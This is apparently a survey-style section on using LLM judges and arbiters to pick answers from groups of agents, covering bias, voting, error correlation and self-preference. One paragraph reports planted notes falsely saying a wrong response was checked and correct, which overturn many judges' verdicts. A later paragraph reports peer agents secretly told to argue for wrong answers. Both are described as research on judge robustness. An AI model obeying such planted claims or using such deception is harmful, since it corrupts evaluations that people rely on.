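A judge that scores each response separately can't have position bias, but its scores tend to be too generous. In JETTS, judges using a five-point scale often gave several of the ten responses the top mark, and pairwise comparison usually worked better. A detailed checklist did help weaker judges in Subramanian's tests, raising Kev-4B from 71.8% to 81.1% on LLMBar, but the five strongest decision models gained almost nothing. Feng and colleagues kept pairwise comparison but had the judge write its criteria once per question,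 before seeing any pair, and found that this reduced inconsistency by 16.1%.

A developer can also treat a flip as a warning and pass the pair to a larger judge. Subramanian passed JudgeBench pairs from Kev-4B to Claude Opus 5.5 whenever Kev-4B's verdict flipped or its confidence was low. This sent 67% of pairs to Opus. The combination was 89.5% accurate, while Opus alone was 94.4% accurate and cost less than one and a half times as much. When pplx-decider judged first and passed on pairs based on a confidence threshold, 41% went to Opus and accuracy was 91.5%. The small judge saves little money here because it passes on so many pairs.

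### Errors that survive reversal

Reversing the option order doesn't help with the 14 pairs in the example that the judge gets wrong in both orders. One common source of such errors is verbosity bias, a preference for longer or more elaborate responses. This bias favors the same response in either position, so reversing the order can't reveal it. Researchers have to change the responses to measure it.

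Yang and colleagues measured bias by adding a fixed, harmless string of padding, and found a bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. Subramanian used RM-Bench, in which the right response is sometimes the more elaborate of the two and sometimes the plainer. Even with both orders averaged, Kev-4B was right on 87.6% of pairs when the right response was more elaborate and 61.6% when it was plainer, a gap of 26 points. The gap was 28.9 points for pplx-flash and 23.3 for the much larger pplx-decider, and 33.1 for the smaller Clef model and 25.6 for the larger. The larger model's gap was therefore about a fifth smaller in each pair, whereas the flip rate of Perplexity's larger model was two-thirds lower than that of its smaller one.

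The gap disappeared when Kev-4B received a reference answer and only had to check whether each response agreed with it. The same method raised Kev-4B's accuracy on JudgeBench to 88.0%. But GPT-5.6, a stronger model, wrote the reference answers, so Kev-4B didn't have to solve the problems itself.

Contradictions among three or more answers are a smaller problem. A judge might prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, without flipping on any pair. Feng and colleagues counted how many of a judge's 30 verdicts on six answers would have to change to fit some ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, the average was 4.1. Its flips alone require at least 3.75 of those changes, so circular preferences account for very few.

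A dishonest or badly trained agent could do more damage. Subramanian added a note to wrong responses telling the judge that someone had checked the response and found it correct. The judges had instructions to ignore such claims. With both option orders averaged, the note overturned 23% of Kev-0.8B's correct verdicts, 32% of Kev-4B's and 36% of Kev-9B's, so the larger judges in this family were easier to mislead. When the judges scored each response against a checklist instead, the figures fell with size, from 42% to 24% to 16%.

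## Does a larger arbiter beat a majority vote?

A majority vote needs no extra model, so an arbiter is worth running only if it beats the vote. On the JETTS benchmark, even the largest judges reliably beat the vote only in mathematics.

An arbiter can change the result of a vote for better or worse, by repairing a wrong vote or breaking a right one. If the vote is right on a share v of questions, and the arbiter repairs a share r of the wrong votes and breaks a share b of the right ones, then

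gain over the vote = (1 − v)r − vb.

The earlier group's pools contain a right answer on 80 questions out of 100, and its vote gets 64 right. That leaves 16 errors an arbiter could correct by choosing from the pool. An arbiter that corrects half of them and changes 5% of the right votes to wrong answers gains 8 questions and loses about 3. If the vote had already been right on 78, the same arbiter would gain 1 and lose about 4. A larger arbiter might correct more errors or introduce fewer, and introducing fewer matters more as the vote gets better.

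### Right answers that groups lose

Ji and colleagues measured how much there was to repair in their medical committees. They ran four arrangements of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three times each on the same 2,450 questions. In the "evidence board" arrangement, five agents answered separately, and a program pooled their evidence. A final model then read the pooled evidence without seeing who wrote each piece, which answer it supported, or how many agents backed each answer.

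| Arrangement | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 39.9% | 1.0 |
| Majority vote of five | 41.1% | 5.0 |
| Open committee with a final judge | 42.2% | 10.7 |
| Evidence board with a final judge | 41.9% | 6.1 |

The committee beat the majority vote by 1.1 points but used twice as many tokens. The evidence board's gain of 0.8 points was within the margin of error. In all three group arrangements, at least one of the first five answers was right on about 55% of questions. The final answer was right 13.1 to 14.4 percentage points less often, so the groups got wrong roughly a quarter of the questions that at least one member had initially got right.

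Most of these losses presumably happened when the right answer was in the minority. On questions where the most common first answer was wrong but another agent had the right one, the committee reported that wrong answer 73% of the time. The evidence board did so 60% of the time, so hiding the vote counts seems to have made the final model less likely to follow the most common answer. But the evidence board's overall accuracy was no higher than the committee's, which suggests it also rejected some majority answers that were right.

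In a separate test, Ji and colleagues made groups of five talk for six full rounds. The longer discussion brought no consistent gain, though it used 33 to 49 times as many tokens as a single answer.

### Can the judge tell which answers are right?

To test whether a judge could have recovered the lost answers, Ji and colleagues collected a large set of answers to each question, drew pools of eight and had a judge rank them. They shuffled the candidates and showed the judge each one's reasoning without the answer attached. They scored the rankings by rank AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right candidate ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one in the same pool. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

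A good rank AUC doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose a pool has two right candidates and six wrong ones, which makes 12 right–wrong pairs. If the judge ranks the right candidates first and fifth, they rank above six and three wrong ones, so the rank AUC is 9/12, or 0.75. If it ranks them second and fourth, they rank above five and four, which also gives 0.75. But an arbiter that takes the judge's top choice gets the question right in the first case and wrong in the second.

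The main test covered 15,336 questions from four benchmarks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both solver and judge. Rank AUC depended strongly on how often the solver got the question right. It was below 0.5, worse than random ranking, where right answers were rarest, and rose steeply as they became more common. Ji and colleagues' fitted curve was halfway between chance and its maximum when 14.7% of the answers were right.

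Pools from harder questions contain fewer right answers, which could explain this pattern. Ji and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 12,184 questions with exactly two right and six wrong candidates in every pool. The curve hardly changed, and its halfway point was now 12.2%. Since every pool had the same mix, something about the questions or their answers must make the judge do worse. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers reject more right answers as problems get harder.

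A test with Mimo v2.5 suggests that the cause is the difficulty of the question rather than the rarity of right answers. Mimo answered the same questions with its reasoning off and with it on, and DeepSeek ranked both sets of answers. With reasoning off, right answers were scarce even on many questions that Mimo could solve when it reasoned. DeepSeek's rank AUC still averaged 0.849 on both sets, and on the answers Mimo gave without reasoning, it hardly varied with how rare the right ones were. So a judge can find a rare right answer if the question isn't too hard for it.

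Ji and colleagues also had different judges rank the same DeepSeek answers. MuSR, in the last column, consists of puzzles such as murder mysteries.

| Judge | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MMLU-Pro, two right and six wrong | MuSR, two right and six wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning on | 0.907 | 0.836 | 0.858 | 0.557 |
| Mimo v2.5, reasoning on | 0.901 | 0.815 | 0.846 | 0.541 |
| Mimo v2.5, reasoning off | 0.886 | 0.745 | 0.841 | 0.524 |

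The choice of judge made much less difference than the choice of task. All three judges did well on MMLU-Pro but little better than chance on the MuSR pools. The judges are two models, one of them at two settings, so the table doesn't compare a range of model sizes. Turning on reasoning in one model changed rank AUC by 7 points on hard science questions and by less than 2 on easier ones.

### Combining the vote with the judge

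A system can use both the vote and the judge. Ji and colleagues tested rules that do this on 81,390 stored pools of eight answers, drawn from 16,278 questions. The answers and the rankings were fixed, so only the rule for choosing the final answer changed.

Each candidate gets a weight of (k − i)^t, where k is the number of candidates, i is the candidate's position in the judge's ranking (starting from 0), and t sets how much the ranking counts. The answer with the highest total weight wins. When t = 0, every candidate has a weight of 1, so the rule is a plain vote. When t = 5 and there are eight candidates, the top one outweighs the other seven combined, so the judge's first choice always wins.

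In the passenger list example, three agents answer 28.1 and two give the correct answer, 29.9. With t = 2, the weights from first rank to last are 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. If the judge ranks the two correct candidates first and fourth, their weights total 29 against 26, and the group answers 29.9. If it ranks them first and last, their weights total 26 against 29, and the group answers 28.1. The judge can overturn a narrow majority, but ranking one minority candidate first isn't always enough.

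The plain vote was right 63.8% of the time and the judge's first choice 69.0%. Combining them with t set to 2, 3 or 4 gave 70.8% to 70.9%, about 1.8 points better than the judge alone, and required no new votes or rankings. Ji and colleagues found the best range for t on the same pools they used to measure its accuracy, but accuracy varied so little within that range that this can't have inflated the result much. The best value differed between benchmarks and between pairs of models, so a developer would need to test it on sample questions.

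The vote may also have been easier to beat than usual. To get varied reasoning, Ji and colleagues asked the model to consider one named option in each attempt, though it could choose another. This probably produced more well-argued wrong answers than ordinary sampling would, and a single candidate was right only 42.5% of the time.

### When the judge helps and when it hurts

The judge's advantage depended on how common right answers were in the full set for each question:

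| Share of answers that were right | Questions | Judge's first choice minus vote |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12.5% | 2,407 | +6.0 points |
| 12.5% to 62.5% | 10,269 | +7.9 points |
| Over 62.5%, but not all | about 3,240 | −3.2 points |

Some of the gain in the top row could come from chance rather than good judgment. When fewer than one answer in eight is right, the majority vote rarely succeeds, but a random pick succeeds up to 12.5% of the time, so an arbiter with no skill could beat the vote by several points. The middle row shows a real advantage for the arbiter, and the bottom row shows that an arbiter can make results worse when the vote is already reliable.

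Separate tests with pools of different sizes measure skill more clearly. In pools of six with exactly one right answer, the judge beat the vote by 40 points, so it must have found that answer at least 40% of the time, compared with 17% for a random pick. In pools of 16 with one to three right answers, it led by 21 points, but a random pick there is right up to 19% of the time, so luck could explain much more of that lead. Where at least a quarter of the candidates were right, the vote beat the judge by 4 points in pools of six and by 8 in pools of 16.

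Across all pools, the judge's lead over the majority vote shrank as the group grew. With two candidates, the lead was 13.5 points. A vote can't do better than a random pick in that case, because the two candidates either agree or tie. By 14 candidates the lead was too small to distinguish from zero, and at 16 the vote was slightly ahead. Ji and colleagues estimate that judging costs between $0.10 and $0.39 per 1,000 extra correct answers for groups of up to six, and $6.28 for groups of 14. A developer with many cheap answers to each question may therefore have little use for an arbiter.

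DeepSeek's lead over the majority vote depended even more on the quality of the solvers than on their number. When it chose among 16 answers from Mimo with reasoning off, its first choice was right 57.7% of the time, 37 points better than the vote. With Mimo's reasoning on, DeepSeek was right 64.8% of the time, only 3 points better than the vote.

The 37-point gain may be weak evidence that DeepSeek compares answers well. With reasoning off, Mimo may often have argued for whichever option the prompt named, which would scatter the votes across the options. DeepSeek could then have done well just by working out the answer and picking the candidate that matched. Another test also suggests this. On 713 pools where right answers were in the minority, DeepSeek's rank AUC was 0.684 when it saw each candidate's answer and reasoning, and 0.654 when it saw only the answer. A judge that sees only answers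 has no reasoning to compare, so it must be relying on its own knowledge or solution. Misleading reasoning still affected DeepSeek's ranking, since rank AUC fell to 0.482 when Ji and colleagues swapped the candidates' reasoning and kept the answers in place.

### Five selectors for five solvers

Song and Zhu (2026), in *A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility*, varied the sizes of the solver and the arbiter separately. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and Qwen3-Max, which they estimated at about 200 billion. Each model attempted 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each model then acted as arbiter for the answers of all five solvers, and Song and Zhu compared the arbiters' choices with a majority vote on up to 21 attempts.

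Their theory concerns susceptibility, which is how fast accuracy improves as the solvers get better. They summarise it as α, the ratio of the selector's improvement to the vote's. If a better solver raises the vote's accuracy by 10 points and the selector's by 8, α is 0.8. They hypothesise that α can't exceed 1 for a fixed selector once the group has enough resources. A selector with α below 1 can still be more accurate than the vote, but its lead shrinks, or its deficit grows, as the solvers improve.

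They argue that as the group's answers approach the best possible result, any selector can add less, and that a fixed model can't create information that is in neither the candidates nor its own parameters. They say this isn't a proof. But a vote doesn't have to approach the best possible result. As one solver makes more attempts, the vote settles on that solver's most common answer, which may be wrong, while the chance that at least one attempt is correct keeps rising. A good selector could then have more room to improve on the vote as the number of attempts grows.

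In the AIME experiment, α was above 1 with five or fewer attempts and fell below 1 at around 12. With 15 to 21 attempts, the vote was more accurate than the average selector for every solver. When Qwen3-Max was the solver, it was also a better selector than any of the smaller models. It came close to the vote's accuracy without passing it, so on this test a larger arbiter did not beat a majority vote.

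The design put the selectors at a disadvantage. They were given a list of distinct answers without the vote counts or the solvers' reasoning. A selector given only a few three-digit numbers has to solve the problem or guess. The majority vote used the counts, which are good evidence when there are 21 attempts. A developer would probably give the arbiter the counts too, and Ji and colleagues' combined rule shows that the two kinds of evidence work better together.

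Sixty problems are also too few to detect small differences. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 6.5 points, so the true figure could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Song and Zhu report much narrower error bars because they count repeated tries at a problem as new problems, four per problem for the vote and 20 for the selectors. Comparing selectors on the same problems removes some of the noise, so the ranking of a very large selector above a very small one is more believable than any single score. The value of α comes from a line through five points, one per solver. The crossing at 12 attempts is an interpolation between 9 and 15, the nearest numbers they tested.

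In another of their experiments, model size made almost no difference. A search program played Tetris and passed its three best moves at each step to one of the same five models, which chose one. All five cleared about the same number of lines. As the program searched more widely, its own first choice improved, but the models' choices improved only about a third as fast. The group's default was already good here, and the arbiter's main effect was to overrule it.

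### Varied groups need a good selector

Ji's and Song's teams mostly tested answers from copies of one model. Mixing models raises coverage but can lower the average quality of the candidates, and *When Agents Disagree* gives a formula for when that trade pays off. Let M be the average quality of the candidates and O the average quality of the best one in each pool. The selector's quality s is how far it gets from M to O:

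s = (quality of its choice − M)/(O − M).

A random pick scores 0 and a perfect selector scores 1. Now compare the mixed group with copies of the best single model, whose quality is μ, and assume that those copies are so alike that selecting among them gains nothing. The mixed group is better if s is above

s* = (μ − M)/(O − M).

If the best model scores 70, the mixed group averages 60 and its best candidate averages 85, then s* is 10/25, or 0.4. For questions with right and wrong answers, M is the accuracy of a random pick and O is coverage. In Picariello and colleagues' system, M was 62.9% and O was 77.6%. The arbiter reached 66.9%, so its s was about 0.27, compared with 0.01 for the majority vote. By this measure, an arbiter can beat a majority vote and still be too weak to justify a more varied group.

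The assumption about copies is doubtful for tasks with right and wrong answers, because one model often gets the same task right on some attempts and wrong on others. Brown and colleagues showed this by having a model attempt software issues repeatedly.

The accompanying experiment used 42 open-ended tasks, such as writing fiction, reviewing code and drafting policy. A mixed group of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced three responses to each task, and the researchers compared the group's final response with one from Opus alone. A win rate of 0.5 means no difference between the group and Opus.

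| Group and method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed group, panel of judges selects | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Mixed group, agents vote for the best response | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Mixed group, a model blends the responses | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Three copies of Opus, panel selects | 0.512 | 0.500 |

The first column overstates the panel's lead because the same three judges selected the responses and then scored them. With independent judges, the panel's lead over the vote falls from 0.31 to about 0.11. The order of the methods barely changes, and blending remains the worst, which is a reason to have an arbiter pick a response instead of writing a new one. The vote in this study also differs from the others in this section. Because open-ended responses seldom match, each agent voted for its favourite, so the agents were judging their own group's responses.

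The result for copies of Opus is hard to accept. The independent judges called all 756 comparisons ties, even though the tasks included stories and poems, which should differ between attempts. One of those judges called nearly everything a tie, so the researchers left it out of the figures above. The judges may have been unable to tell good responses from slightly better ones.

The panel consisted of Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The first two are cheaper versions of two of the models whose work they judged. This panel of mostly lesser models still picked responses that independent judges preferred to Opus's own. The study didn't test a stronger or weaker panel, so it shows that the selection method matters, but not whether a larger judge would choose better.

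### Asking the arbiter more often

A developer who can't afford a larger arbiter can call the same one several times and take a majority vote of its choices. Lee and colleagues tried this with their web agents, using gpt-oss-120b as both agent and arbiter. At each step, the agent proposed five actions and the arbiter chose one.

| Method | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.4% | 20.2% |
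| Arbiter, 1 call | 42.8% | 27.4% |
| Arbiter, 5 calls | 44.2% | 26.3% |
| Arbiter, 10 calls | 44.6% | 30.7% |
| Arbiter, 20 calls | 42.0% | 29.3% |

On WebArena-Lite, a single arbiter call beat the vote by 0.4 points, or two task attempts out of 495. The rise and fall with more calls is probably mostly noise too, since 20 calls gave the best result with three proposed actions instead of five. The arbiter helped much more on Online-Mind2Web, where voting lowered the agent's score from 22.6% with one proposal to 15.1% with twenty. Lee and colleagues suspect that differently worded versions of the same action split the vote.

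The arbiter sometimes overruled the agent's proposals when nearly all of them agreed. In one case, nine of ten proposals were for the same action. The arbiter chose the tenth and the task failed, though the majority's action led to success in another run. Tasks where the arbiter never overruled a near-unanimous majority succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for tasks where it did so at least once. This comparison overstates the harm, because a task that is going badly tends to take more steps, which gives the arbiter more chances to overrule a majority.

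Lee and colleagues' remedy, calling the arbiter only when the vote was close, gives better evidence that overruling was harmful. They measured closeness by the margin, the difference in vote share between the two most popular actions. With a threshold of 0.5, a 4–1 vote stands because its margin is 0.6, while a 3–2 vote, with a margin of 0.2, goes to the arbiter. This rule raised success on WebArena-Lite to 47.9% and used fewer tokens than arbitrating every step. But 47.9% is the best result from many thresholds, and all the scores in the search are whole numbers of tasks out of 165, which suggests one run per setting instead of three. The average over all thresholds, 45.6%, is a fairer estimate and is still 2.4 points above the 43.2% for voting with ten proposed actions. On Online-Mind2Web, a similar rule reached 32.0%.

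### Reopening a decision

A governor can also make a group discuss its answer again. Kwak (2026), in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, tested fixed rules for doing this, modelled on three theories of human leadership. "Transactional" control checks each answer against a standard and ends the discussion quickly. "Transformational" control gives the agents a shared goal and different lines to explore. "Situational" control reopens the discussion when the agents disagree and ends it once two of the three agents agree.

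Every rule started from the same stored first answers, so any difference from the first vote came from what happened afterwards. Kwak ran the three rules with three models on four sets of questions, giving 36 comparisons with the first vote. Only two showed a significant gain, both for Llama 4 Scout on questions about social norms. In those two comparisons, the first vote was right 42.7% of the time, situational control 51.3% and transformational control 48.3%. Only situational control was also ahead of ordinary discussion without a controller, by 8 points.

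Situational control repaired 28.5% of the wrong votes in that setting. Out of 100 questions, the vote got 57 wrong, and situational control repaired about 16 of them. Since the final accuracy was 51.3%, it must also have turned about 8 of the 43 right votes wrong. In a group with a better vote, losing right votes at that rate could outweigh the repairs. On a set of questions about the most likely explanation for an event, gpt-oss-120b's first vote was right 92% of the time. There, a controller that repaired half of the errors would lose the entire gain if it turned one in 23 right votes wrong.

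Controllers also didn't always help when the first vote was unreliable. On the same social questions, the first votes of gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B were right only 42% and 39% of the time, and no controller improved on them significantly. Kwak's explanation is that a controller helps only if the agents can reach the right answer with direction but wouldn't reach it just by talking. That fits the results, but the evidence that a controller can help comes from one model and one set of questions, as Kwak acknowledges. People also only partly agreed on the answers to these questions, so some of the votes marked wrong may have been errors that no discussion could fix.

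## Do larger arbiters repeat the group's errors?

An arbiter can correct a wrong vote only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Suppose a group's vote is wrong on 20 out of 100 questions, and the arbiter alone would also get 20 wrong. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the arbiter is wrong on only about 4 of the group's 20, so it could correct the other 16. If it fails on the same 20 questions, it can correct none of them, even though its accuracy is still 80%.

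Those 16 repairs aren't guaranteed. If the arbiter's errors were unrelated to the group's, it would also be wrong on 16 questions that the group got right, so it still has to determine which answer is right when they disagree. If they never disagree, the arbiter has no sign of which group answers might be wrong.

A larger arbiter usually makes fewer errors, which limits how many it can share with the group. If the group gets 20 questions wrong and the arbiter gets only 5 wrong, they can share at most 5 errors. Shared errors therefore matter most when the arbiter is only slightly better than the group.

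### Measuring shared errors

Error correlation, r, is the degree to which two models are wrong on the same items. If each model is wrong on a share e of items, and both are wrong on a share j, then

r = (j − e²)/(e(1 − e)).

The error correlation r is 0 when the models' errors overlap only as much as chance would produce, and 1 when the models always fail together. If each model is wrong on 20 of 100 questions and 12 of those are the same, r = (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5. The share of one model's errors that the other repeats is e + (1 − e)r, where e is each model's error rate. In this example it is 60%.

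Correlation also reduces what a group gains from extra votes. If every pair among N voters has correlation r, their average vote is only as reliable as that of

N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

independent voters. Five voters with r = 0.95 count as about 1.04, and five with r = 0.7 as about 1.3. Adding more voters barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, or about 1.4 when r = 0.7.

Two models can have correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 5% chance of error for each model, and half are hard, with a 55% chance. Even if the models err independently on each question, the correlation between their errors (r) is about 0.3, because both make most of their errors on the hard questions. A more able arbiter could correct some of those errors, but an equally able one from another developer would also err often on the hard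 questions.

### Votes from one judge

Yang and colleagues measured error correlation in juries made up of a single judge. The judge voted several times on the same pair of responses, with enough randomness for its verdicts to vary. On LLMBar, the correlation (r) was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

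That jury is a poor example of the problem because its judge is wrong more often than right. Five independent votes from such a judge would be right about 43% of the time, less often than a single vote. Stronger evidence is that r predicts jury accuracy well in general. A formula that assumed independent votes was typically off by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, while one that included r was off by 0.8 and 0.4.

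In the second formula, each item has its own probability of a right verdict. When r is close to 1, nearly all of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the judge is consistently right on some items and consistently wrong on others, and asking it again changes little. This may be why Lee and colleagues' web agents gained little from calling the same arbiter up to 20 times.

### Twenty-eight models on the same items

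Different models share fewer errors than repeated samples of one model, but they still share many. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 20 open models with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters and 8 frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs, and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. About half the items were good.

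Li and Hai report latent correlation, which is usually higher than r. They assume that a model gives each item a hidden score and approves the item if the score passes a cutoff. Latent correlation is the correlation between two models' hidden scores. For two models that are each right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an r of about 0.37, so five such models count as about two independent voters.

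| Votes compared | Latent correlation |
|---|---|
| One model, sampled again | 1.00 (median) |
| Open models from different families, good items | 0.58 |
| Open models from different families, bad items | 0.60 |
| Frontier models, false factual claims | 0.90 |
| Frontier models, misconceptions | 0.78 |

On average, models shared errors about as much on bad items as on good ones, but some pairs shared more on bad items, especially false claims and misconceptions. When they do, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than near-unanimous approval. In one of Li and Hai's calculations, shared errors made a bad item more likely to win all nine votes than if the voters were independent, so an eight-to-one vote was better evidence that the item was good than a unanimous one. A governor that reopens only divided decisions would miss such errors.

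The frontier models' higher correlations suggest that capable models share more of their errors, but these correlations come from only 3 pairs of models for factual claims and 10 for misconceptions. The method also can't measure a model that approves or rejects more than 95% of the good or bad items, so it excludes the models that make the fewest errors.

Correlation limits what any number of voters can achieve. Under Li and Hai's model, if each voter is right with probability p and the latent correlation is ρ, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

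Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this is about 14%, compared with 20% for a single voter. Li and Hai prove that some error remains under any rule that uses only the votes. An arbiter that reads the agents' reasoning has more to go on, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

Written reasoning also seems to make errors less alike, at least among open models. When eleven of them reasoned before voting, latent correlation on bad items, measured on the same pairs, fell by 0.19 for factual claims and 0.11 for misconceptions. The frontier models showed no clear change, but too few pairs were measurable to rule one out.

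### Questions that every model gets wrong

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures how often every model fails at once. All 67 models, from 21 developers, were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%. An arbiter that picks from these models' answers can therefore score at most 94.8%, which is 11.2 percentage points above the best single model's 83.6%.

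Correlations between pairs of models can't reveal this ceiling. Suppose models A, B and C each get two of four questions wrong:

| | A is wrong on | B is wrong on | C is wrong on | All three are wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | none |

In both groups, every pair of models shares exactly one error, so r = 0 for every pair. But an arbiter choosing from the first group's answers can never get question 1 right, because every model in it gets that question wrong, while in the second group at least one model answers each question correctly. In Chen's data, a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on the same 2.3% of the MATH-500 problems, less than half the actual share.

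The format of a question also affects whether all the models get it wrong. On each of 130 multiple-choice GPQA questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions, every model tested was wrong on 10 of them. With four options and dozens of models, at least one will usually guess right. An arbiter gains little from this, because the reasoning behind a lucky guess gives it no good reason to choose that answer.

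Some of the 17 failures on MATH-500 may not be real. An error in the answer key marks every model wrong at once, and so does a grading program that can't read an unusual but correct answer. Chen corrected one grading fault that had changed one model's score by 26 points, but the best model's 83.6% still looks low for a frontier model on these problems.

The ceiling doesn't strictly apply to an arbiter that can write its own answer. But an arbiter that is one of the 67 models has already failed these problems once on its own, so it would need the other models' wrong attempts to help it find the correct answer.

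### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Li and Hai cite an earlier study on this question, *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), which linked models' capability to the similarity of their errors, and that similarity to bias in judges. Goel and colleagues measured similarity by agreement beyond chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them even if their errors are unrelated. In its simplest form, the corrected measure is

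(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

If those two models actually agree on 91% of questions, they score (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5.

Other studies had similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 350 models, found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same provider, according to Chen's summary. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found more overlap among leading commercial models than among open ones, and Li and Hai's few frontier pairs fit that pattern.

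However, faulty answer keys could produce the same trend. Suppose 10 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, every good model is marked wrong on them, and all other errors are independent. Two models with a 30% error rate then have an error correlation of about 0.02, because the faulty questions are a small part of their errors. For two models with a 3% error rate, the correlation is about 0.33, even though their real mistakes are independent. Very hard questions could also raise the correlation this way, but those shared errors would be real.

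For an arbiter, the number of shared errors matters more than the correlation. In this example, both weaker models are wrong on about 95 questions, and both better models on about 10. A larger arbiter can therefore correct more of a weaker group's errors even if capable models are more similar to each other. The similarity is more worrying when the group's models are as capable as the arbiter, because the arbiter then has few errors to correct and makes many of the same ones.

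### Preferring its own answer

The arbiter is often one of the solvers, or a copy of one, and has to judge its own answer against another. Researchers call a model's tendency to choose its own answer self-preference. Choosing its own answer isn't a fault when that answer is better, as it more often is for larger models.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the two cases by using mathematics, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. The study tested 11 judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models, seeing each pair of answers in both orders.

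More accurate models preferred their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. In mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still preferred it 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. When their own answer was wrong, more accurate models tended to prefer it more often, most clearly on those two tests.

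These figures are compatible because most of the seven other models were weaker than Qwen2.5-72B, so when its answer differed from another model's, its own was usually correct. In a group of equally capable models, it would be wrong in about half of such disagreements. Even if it chose its own answer every time it was right, it would settle at most (100 + 14)/2 = 57% of them correctly, slightly more than the 50% expected from chance.

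A judge that re-solves the problem could behave this way even if it doesn't recognise or favour its own writing. A better test of favouritism would be to show the judge the same wrong answer written by another model.

Part of the trend with capability may also come from testing each judge only on questions it got wrong itself. Weak models get many easy questions wrong, and those mistakes are easy to see next to a correct solution. A strong model's errors are mostly on hard questions, where any judge would struggle. Isolating the effect of size would require comparing judges on questions they all got wrong.

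Chen and colleagues found that writing longer reasoning before the verdict made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. That fits Li and Hai's finding that reasoning makes open models' errors less alike.

### Following a wrong majority

An arbiter can also repeat an error it wouldn't have made alone, because it sees that most of the group agrees. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) measured this in *LLMs Trust Their Own* with 12 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answered multiple-choice questions alone. For each question it got right, it then saw seven scripted participants give the same wrong answer, as a letter with no argument.

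On average, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when they reasoned first. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, did so 40.8% of the time, while none of the other eleven exceeded 16.9%. Size therefore seems to help somewhat at the bottom of the range, but the other models differ much less. The test may also understate the benefit of size, because a larger model gets more hard questions right alone, including some it answers with low confidence, and is tested on those too.

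Wrong answers appear to mislead an arbiter more when they come with arguments than when it sees only the answer letters. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, a representative agent read answers and supporting arguments from five peers before it decided. Some of the peers had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Most representatives withstood one or two of these adversaries, but their accuracy fell sharply at three, a majority of the peers. With all five peers arguing for a wrong answer, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. A reasoning model in the same role was similarly vulnerable.

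More capable representatives resisted a small minority of adversaries better than Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy fell from the first adversary onwards. But the more capable representatives lost accuracy more steeply once adversaries had a majority. Larger adversaries were also more persuasive, and a 14-billion-parameter representative coped better when its adversaries had only 7 billion parameters. As with verifiers facing strong solvers, a larger arbiter loses some of its advantage when the rest of the group is also larger.

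Both experiments make deference look worse than it usually is, because the majority was wrong by design. In an ordinary group, the majority's answer is evidence, and an arbiter that ignored it would overturn many correct decisions. An arbiter should defer more when the agents' errors are more independent. Five agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 deserve only slightly more weight than one agent, even if they are unanimous. The correlation is hard to infer from five matching answers, so a developer should measure it on sample questions or hide the vote count from the arbiter.

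### An arbiter from another family

A common proposal for avoiding shared errors is to choose an arbiter from a different model family. It should have different training data and tendencies, and so make different mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more when the verifier came from a different family than the model it checked, which supports this idea.

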